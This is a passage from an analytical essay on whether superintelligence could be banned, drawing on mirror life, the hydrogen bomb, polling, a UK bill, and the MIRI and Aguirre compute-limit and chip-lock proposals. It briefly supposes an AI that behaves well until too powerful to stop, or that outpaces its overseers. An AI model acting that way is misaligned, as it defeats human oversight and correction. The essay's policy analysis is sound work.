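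Some of the 38 signatories were giving up their own ambitions. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that they included recipients of a three-million-dollar government grant awarded in 2019 to make mirror cells. But the sacrifice was limited, because chemists can make mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs, without mirror bacteria. The signatories didn't ask for new restrictions on that work.

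No one had reported a reproducing mirror organism by February 2026, and creating one was probably at least ten years away, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). BBC Science Focus reports that a month later the UN's scientific advisers said laboratories had already built several of the basic parts. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. But The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert who is disappointed that funders haven't imposed one, and Britain's main research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on misuse.

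Scientists also disagree about where to stop. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has been working towards a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, according to Smithsonian Magazine. WHO notes that some scientists consider building one a red line. Zhu thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science, and in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he and others call a broad moratorium on early research premature. People who want to ban superintelligence face a similar difficulty, because the steps towards it are useful and each one looks fairly harmless.

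In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, published by RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) propose that America commit clearly to never developing mirror life, "even if other actors are suspected of pursuing it". A principled halt would make the same commitment about superintelligence. They argue that mirror life could be catastrophic whoever made it, that there would be few reliable warning signs, and that containment might become impossible as soon as anyone succeeded. Many people say the same about superintelligence, but hardly anyone thinks a mirror bacterium would make its owner rich or powerful, as superintelligence might.

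### The hydrogen bomb

Some scientists tried to stop the development of a weapon that did promise power. In October 1949, weeks after America detected the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of government advisers led by Robert Oppenheimer opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Six of the eight members present wrote that such a bomb "should never be produced". They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, America could retaliate just as well with its atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted America to invite other countries to join it in renouncing the bomb.

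On January 31, 1950, President Truman asked his officials whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he told them to go ahead with an American one. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, with a yield almost 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and the Soviets tested one of similar design three years later.

The six had used the same argument that Nixon accepted twenty years later, that America could retaliate with other weapons. But Nixon already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and his defence secretary was glad to give up the biological ones. Truman had just lost America's atomic monopoly, and several powerful officials and members of Congress were demanding the hydrogen bomb.

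Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought a pause was worth trying anyway. He argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that America could have waited to see what the Soviets did and still caught up before they gained a dangerous lead. York's argument is persuasive for bombs, which take years to build in large numbers, but less so for an AI that might improve itself within weeks.

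| Case | Who refused, and why | What they gave up | How others checked | Who cheated | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Nixon, mostly by calculation; later most states | A working weapon America didn't need | No inspections | The Soviet Union; the CIA on a tiny scale | 57 years so far in America |
| South Africa's bombs | The government, by calculation | Six bombs | International inspectors, afterwards | Nobody known | Since about 1990 |
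| Sweden's bomb programme | The government, on both grounds | A bomb it could probably have built | International inspectors | Nobody known | Since the 1960s |
| Ukraine's warheads | The government, for aid and promises | About 1,900 strategic warheads it couldn't launch | Russia received the warheads | Russia, by invading | Since 1996 |
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists, as a precaution | Some experiments | Colleagues | Nobody known | About seven months |
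| Heritable gene editing | Scientists and many states, on both grounds | Possible treatments and profits | Ethics committees and colleagues | He Jiankui | Since 2015, with one known breach |
| Mirror life | Scientists, because of the danger | A long-term research goal | Funders and colleagues | Nobody known | Since 2024 |
| Hydrogen bomb | Advisers, largely on principle; Truman overruled them | Nothing in the end | No checks | Does not apply | Three months |

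### Which cases count

The list of successes is misleading. A ban that is being broken in secret looks successful until someone reveals the breach, so the biological weapons ban seemed much more effective in 1975 than it was. People also find it easy to renounce what they don't much want. The list may also omit cases of restraint, because researchers can quietly drop a technology without leaving a record.

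Nuclear weapons offer the best numbers on how often states renounce a technology. By common estimates, about thirty states have at least explored building them and ten have succeeded, of which only South Africa gave up bombs it had made itself. This record is encouraging for efforts to limit how many states have a technology, but much less so for efforts to keep every state from having it, as a ban on superintelligence requires.

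AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, deals with one of these biases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project collects only cases where somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Nixon's and de Klerk's decisions probably wouldn't qualify, because they mainly served their own countries' interests. The group's best example is geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, which its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values at one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. That is more than anyone earns from AI today. But most of the benefit would be spread across the world, and no company could keep it, so the temptation for any one company is much smaller than the total value.

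In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace argued that people often hold back valuable technologies, and that those who call AI unstoppable have mostly not looked at this record. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy are less hopeful in *Beyond MAD?* (2018). They cite climate policy and the near-impossibility of complete nuclear disarmament as failures of coordination, and warn that an outright ban might attract people who enjoy breaking rules. They prefer the precedent of the International Space Station, and suggest that countries build one safe AGI together. Grace is right that restraint is possible, but it can still be rare when a technology promises large gains.

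### Does superintelligence have what the lasting refusals had?

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes the success of the mirror-life halt to five conditions:

- The field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable.
- No commercial money had gone into the dangerous part.
- The community was small enough to coordinate.
- No state had staked its position on getting there first.
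- The pioneers could be persuaded to abandon their own work.

AI clearly fails the second condition and, at least in America, the fourth, and it half meets the other three. Researchers disagree about the danger. Only a few companies can train the largest models, but they employ thousands of people. Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, but many other pioneers didn't. Mint suggests that all five conditions had to hold at once, but one case can't establish that. South Africa and Sweden gave up the bomb even though both governments had once wanted it badly.

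The main thing the lasting refusals share is that those who refused expected to gain little from the technology. South Africa's bombs had lost their purpose, and Ukraine would have struggled to use its warheads. AI companies and the Trump administration, by contrast, expect to gain a great deal from winning the race to superintelligence. Their incentive is similar to the one for building the hydrogen bomb, or stronger, because companies could sell superintelligence to the public, unlike hydrogen bombs.

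Stigma also helps a renunciation last, though it often takes time to develop. Making germ weapons is now considered shameful, and He Jiankui became notorious as soon as the news broke that he had created gene-edited babies. Most Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute said they didn't want superintelligence before it was safe, but working for a leading AI company still brings money and prestige. Substitutes look more promising because narrower AI could provide some of the same medical and scientific advances, but it can't provide the power over rivals that some governments want.

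Visible facilities help states trust each other's promises more than they help states keep their own. America has kept its promise to give up biological weapons without inspections because it had little use for them, while the Soviets could hide a huge programme in buildings that looked like vaccine plants. Training the largest AI models is easier to detect because it takes data centres that satellites can see, but satellite images can't show whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions.

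Mirror life is in one way a more hopeful comparison than nuclear weapons. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that nuclear weapons gave their owners a strategic advantage and were already in use when experts raised the alarm, while nobody has made mirror bacteria and their benefits seem slight. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet either. If governments came to think it would probably escape its makers' control, they would expect to gain about as little from it as from mirror bacteria. Oppenheimer's committee couldn't use that argument against the hydrogen bomb, because the bomb would do what Truman wanted.

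## Laws, treaties and enforcement

Voters could make a government give up superintelligence even if the government still hoped to gain from it, much as opposition among Social Democrats helped turn Sweden against nuclear weapons. Most Americans seem to like the idea of waiting, but it's less clear that they would accept the sacrifices a ban would require or the methods that might be needed to enforce it.

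### What people tell pollsters

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025, and released the results with the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Sixty-four percent wanted to hold back superhuman AI, either until it is proven safe and controllable or forever, so the figure doesn't measure how many Americans want a permanent ban. The institute was also campaigning for a prohibition, so it had an interest in a high number.

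The wording of a poll affects its result, though perhaps not enough to reverse it. In 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 Americans, and 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research. YouGov had found between 58% and 61% in favour, and Rethink Priorities thought its own, more neutral wording might explain the difference. Taking ten points off the institute's 64% would still leave a small majority.

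People also like safety rules more than bans. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults, 87% wanted a law making developers prove their systems are safe before release, while 60% wanted to outlaw AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, the nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban, commissioned the poll. Pew did not ask about a ban in its February 2026 poll, in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly.

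Few of these questions mention a drawback. Gallup came closest in 2025, when 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But slower AI is a vague drawback, and climate polls show that support can fall when people are given a specific one. In a 2018 survey by the University of Chicago and the Associated Press, 57% of Americans said they would pay $1 a month to fight climate change, but only 23% would pay $40. Support for banning superintelligence might fall in a similar way if pollsters mentioned smaller pensions or later cures. It might also have risen since the institute's poll, which was taken before the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

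### A crime with a life sentence

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the group wrote the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. The details here come from the group's published draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which may differ from the text before Parliament.

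The draft defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower, evade or replace the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't depend on a comparison with human thinking. Anyone who deliberately tries to develop such a system, or recklessly risks doing so, would commit a crime and could go to prison for life. A company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For Anthropic, 10% of the past year's revenue would be about $3.5 billion. The court would also have to order the destruction of the model, unless investigators needed it as evidence.

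Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code is a defence. The definition depends on a system's capabilities, not its goals, so even a perfectly aligned superintelligence would probably be illegal. The offence has no exception for when a rival country is ahead. It also binds the Crown, so ministers couldn't order a superintelligence for the army. This is about as close to a principled halt as a law can come, although any later Parliament could repeal it.

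The draft also covers steps towards superintelligence. It lists four worrying skills: hacking, manipulating people into causing harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Training meant to materially improve any of these skills would count as helping to develop superintelligence. Trying to automate AI research, which Zvi describes as Anthropic's central plan, would also count.

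This part of the draft is very broad. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too, so a company could hardly train a stronger general-purpose model in Britain without worrying about prosecution. Ministers would have to set out the precautions that developers must take, and show Parliament that these went no further than the danger required. But Google DeepMind, the most important AI laboratory in Britain, has an American parent that could move the work to California. Aguirre argues that companies can usually get round a local ban by moving. The draft therefore also requires progress towards an international agreement.

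The bill probably won't become law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government wouldn't support it but was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely pass because Parliament has so little time for them, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) adds that members often propose them to draw attention to an issue. This seems to be part of Sobel's aim, since he says the bill will "compel the government to reckon with the threats". He wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 next year.

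In February Lord Leong told the House of Lords, on the government's behalf, that some experts think AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Sobel has also proposed a more modest measure, an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres in Britain to shut down in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, more than ten MPs from several parties support it. Such a power could limit an accident in those data centres, but it wouldn't stop a system running abroad.

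The American bill that combines a ban with a pause comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. An American law would apply to most of the leading laboratories, so it would matter far more than a British one. But to become law, the bill needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress, and Trump told Xi in November that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI.

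### A treaty that counts chips

The most detailed plan for a worldwide ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at MIRI published in November 2025. It includes a complete draft treaty. Most of its limits are on computation, measured in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that a computer performs. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The treaty would work like this:

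1. Each country promises not to build superintelligence, which the treaty defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody knows how close is too close, each country also gives up work that materially advances towards it.
2. Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or add more than 10²³ to an existing one. For any run above 10²², the developer must show inspectors the code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site.
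3. Within 120 days, each country finds every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and puts it in a declared facility. The H100 is a common AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
4. Inspectors track new AI chips from the factory to the data centre. A factory that they can't monitor has to stop making them.
5. Inspectors, cameras and power meters check what the chips are doing. Companies can keep running old models, but if nobody can tell whether a cluster is training a new one, its owner has to switch it off.
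6. Countries restrict research that would make general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, help people train it outside monitored sites, or produce better AI chips. AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, can continue.
7. Intelligence agencies look for cheating, members can demand inspections of suspicious sites, and whistleblowers and their families can claim asylum.
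8. If members find a violation, or a country outside the treaty starts building, they begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They may then "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project by other means.

America and China would run the system together, and each could veto the decisions of its technical staff. The limits are strict. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times that number. The limit is low because better algorithms get more out of the same computation each year.

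The treaty would last until the danger has passed, possibly for decades. Its designers suggest that countries might lift it once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and agree on methods that work for superintelligence. The prohibition is therefore conditional. The designers also expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of someone else's secret project against the risk of tearing up the treaty and building superintelligence themselves, whereas a leader who refused on principle would already have ruled out building it.

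They admit that no government would sign this today, and propose starting with measures that build trust and adding the rest in stages. Arms control has often worked this way, but a slow start also gives countries more time to hide chips.

### A higher limit with locks in the chips

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes a much looser limit and would require much less of governments. He would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the MIRI limit and more than any AI system had used when he wrote in March 2025. He would also cap how fast a model may run at 10²⁰ operations a second, which by his figures is very roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. The second cap addresses the danger that a system could outpace its human overseers by thinking very quickly, which the first cap does not cover.

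He would build much of the enforcement into the chips. Phones already have hardware that makes them useless to a thief, and AI chips could have something similar. A chip could refuse to connect to chips that aren't on an approved list. It could also require a new licence periodically, so that the issuer could turn a model off by withholding the next one. A chip could also prove roughly where it is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a signal within a millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres from the sender.

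| | MIRI's draft treaty | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
| Limit on running speed | None fixed in advance | 10²⁰ operations a second |
| Where oversight starts | More than 16 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |
| Main method of checking | Inspectors at data centres | Reports from companies, and security features in chips |
| AI research | Restricts work on general AI | No general restriction |

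Aguirre relies on lawsuits and licences to govern AI that falls below his limits. Developers of AI that is very capable, general and autonomous would be liable for any harm it did, even if they had been careful, and in some cases executives could face criminal charges. Developers could escape the strictest liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow or passive. He hopes this would make companies unwilling to build human-level AI until they could control it. It seems plausible that liability would deter companies from risking ordinary accidents, but not from risking extinction, since nobody could sue afterwards.

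### Secret projects, better algorithms and absent states

The largest data centres are hard to hide because they need so much land and electricity. MIRI's researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s, but they're unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be very hard to find. On their assumptions about how efficiently chips run, 1,000 hidden H100s would exceed the treaty's training limit in about 12 days.

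People have already trained models well above that limit without producing a superintelligence, so this is less serious than it sounds. If training a superintelligence took 10²⁷ operations, the same hidden cluster would need about 32 years. Most of the treaty's protection comes from this gap between the amount of computation it forbids and the amount that is dangerous. Aguirre's limit leaves a smaller gap, or possibly none. Under it, a company with 100,000 H100s could legally reach 10²⁷ operations in about four months, and nobody knows whether the result would be safe.

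Past trends suggest that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve in a little over six years what takes 10²⁷ now. If restrictions on research slowed the improvement to 1.3 times a year, it would take about 26 years. These numbers are rough, but they show why a ban that lasts for decades can't rely on counting chips alone.

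Progress can also come in sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone brought about as much progress as two ordinary years. A completely different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and MIRI's researchers admit that inspectors could easily miss such a project. Aguirre concedes that his caps would get harder to maintain as hardware improves and might one day become irrelevant, but he thinks they would still provide valuable time.

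Another gap in the treaty is that it lets companies keep running existing models, because in August 2025 those models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assessment is now more than a year old. If today's models can do a large part of AI research, inspectors would also have to monitor what people ask the models to do, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

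Treaty members would refuse to sell chips or chipmaking machines to countries that stayed out. Those countries would have trouble getting chips elsewhere, because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs. Joining would therefore be the easiest way to keep using AI. The restriction should work well against most countries. It would work less well against China, which is developing its own chip industry, but China would have to be a founding member anyway.

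The treaty would be hardest to enforce against a founding member that left. Because it leaves AI chips intact, America or China could expel the inspectors and start a huge training run within days. If countries destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need ten years or more to rebuild. MIRI's researchers considered this but decided it wasn't clearly worth losing useful AI. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on what the other members were prepared to do in the first few weeks after a withdrawal.

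### Watching the researchers

Limits on research would affect people more directly than limits on chips. Under the draft treaty, nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research. American and Chinese officials would interview scientists who had worked in the field, track their employment, and place auditors in some former AI companies. Governments would set penalties heavy enough to deter people, and the treaty's designers suggest considering whether a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence should count as a crime against humanity.

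By one estimate, the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom a few hundred may be essential, so surveillance could begin with a small group. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. If the important ideas came from outside the leading companies, officials would have to watch many more people.

They accept that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is worse because an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of everyone else. That is a strong reply if superintelligence is coming soon. If it's decades away or impossible, the surveillance would take away real freedom for very little benefit. Aguirre's plan is better in this respect because it could work with reports from a few large companies and wouldn't require access to anyone's data or models.

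The treaty would let two governments, one of which jails its critics, decide what scientists everywhere may study. That should especially worry people who reject superintelligence because they think humans should govern themselves. They can still support the treaty, since people can repeal a bad law more easily than they can remove a superintelligence. But they should insist on narrow powers, courts that can overrule the inspectors, and a date by which governments have to renew the restrictions.

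### Bombing a data centre

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden computing cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should fear war less than a violation of the ban and accept some risk of a nuclear exchange. He wanted governments to enforce the ban by treaty and was not calling for private people to attack laboratories.

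*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using threats without a ban. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. Under their scheme, "mutual assured AI malfunction", if a state seems about to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They would begin with spying and secret cyberattacks and could escalate to bombing data centres. Ideally, the threat of sabotage deters every state from making the attempt.

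The scheme in *Superintelligence Strategy* requires no refusal, since a state can keep improving its AI as long as its rivals don't feel threatened. The paper also calls for America to remain competitive. The scheme depends on each side noticing a threat in time. A rival can see a new data centre from space, but not a better algorithm, and if AI began to improve itself within weeks, there might be no time to move from spying to sabotage. Frightened governments might therefore attack early, on poor evidence.

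Past attacks on nuclear sites are not very encouraging precedents for bombing data centres. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor that wasn't yet running, and killed eleven people. The UN Security Council condemned the attack unanimously. Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium. A strike on a data centre might similarly delay one project while convincing its owners to hide the next. It would also be far more dangerous against a country with nuclear weapons, and the two countries most able to build superintelligence, America and China, both have them.

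Whether someone who refuses on principle can support such a strike depends on the principle. An absolute pacifist can't support it, though she can support inspections and export controls. A contingent pacifist objects to war mainly because it kills civilians, so she might accept sabotaging an empty building but not an attack that could start a nuclear war. Someone whose only rule is that nobody may build superintelligence could support bombing the people who build it without breaking that rule.

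But many refusers accept that rule because they think it's wrong to impose a serious risk of death on people who haven't agreed to it, and that principle applies to bombing too. If a strike has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people, the government that orders it is gambling with their lives, as Olle Häggström's taxi driver gambles with the lives of his passengers.

The government could answer that the data centre endangers the same people. If the superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the strike is sure to prevent it, the average person's risk of death falls from 10% to about 0.24%. Most people would presumably agree to the strike, as they would if an asteroid were coming. But if the risk from the data centre is only 0.1%, the strike more than doubles the danger. The country under attack will probably believe the lower number, and the attacker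 will not have consulted the rest of the world.

A refuser who cares about consent can support sanctions, chip controls and sabotage that endangers hardly anyone, though broad sanctions can also kill people. She could support a riskier strike only if the evidence of danger was strong enough to convince people with no stake in the race. The case for a strike would be stronger if the target country had signed a treaty allowing such attacks, because its government would at least have consented on behalf of its citizens.

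Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought it wrong even to threaten what it would be wrong to do, because the threat involves a real intention to carry it out. On their view, a government may threaten to cut the power to an illegal data centre if cutting it would be permissible, but may not threaten to destroy the city around it. A bluff wouldn't solve the problem, since a rival that saw through it would carry on building.

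### Accidents as a route to a ban

All these plans need political support that doesn't yet exist, and a frightening accident might create it. Sobel calls the present moment "an early warning shot" and says there may not be many more. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing small AI accidents can make people complacent and a ban less likely. They propose that people who want a ban use accidents and near misses to win one.

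In *Automation and Its Discontents*, published in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred doubt that it's permissible to make serious accidents much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also doubt that this strategy would work. Companies can describe a small accident as a glitch that they have fixed, while a huge one may come too late. And a dangerous AI might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, in which case there would be no earlier accident to prompt a ban.

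Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never proposed causing accidents. They want to put more effort into turning an accident into policy after it happens. They also don't think they are allowing accidents in the sense that matters morally, which usually involves someone who is expected to help and knows that she could have prevented the harm. In a looser sense everyone allows accidents, because nobody does everything possible to prevent them.

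The reply works for a campaigner who has a speech ready for the day after a disaster. It wouldn't excuse a safety researcher who finds a fault and keeps quiet in the hope that it will hurt somebody, because she is the person others expect to act. A researcher who gives up safety work to campaign for a ban is a less clear case, between these two. She may make an accident slightly more likely, but she doesn't know of one she could have stopped. Someone who refuses to gamble with other people's lives can choose to leave safety work for the campaign, but can't choose to keep quiet about a fault she has found.

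Sterri and Skjelbred would rather use unemployment to build support for a ban on advanced AI research. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions could unite with small businesses and others to demand one. The job losses would have to be sudden, because if they were gradual, governments could buy off angry workers, and workers might blame themselves for not learning new skills. So in the short run the strategy might mean speeding up automation and opposing measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a universal basic income.

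Sterri and Skjelbred call speeding up automation to build support for a ban "ethically dubious" but better than exploiting accidents, because we normally let firms replace workers with machines. We allow that partly because automation makes nearly everyone richer in the long run. That defence is weaker here, since the plan aims to stop the technology before it delivers most of its promised gains. The plan also needs some people to speed up automation while their allies organize the workers it displaces. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that it could backfire if the public found out, and that mass unemployment might bring authoritarian governments to power instead of a ban.

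Cappelen and colleagues also know of no good case in which labour unrest led to a permanent ban on automating an industry. The Luddites, who fought textile machines in 19th-century England, lost. Their closest example is New Jersey, where drivers still may not pump their own petrol. AI would also be harder to give up once the economy depended on it. And even if angry workers won a ban in Europe, they would have little influence over policy in China.
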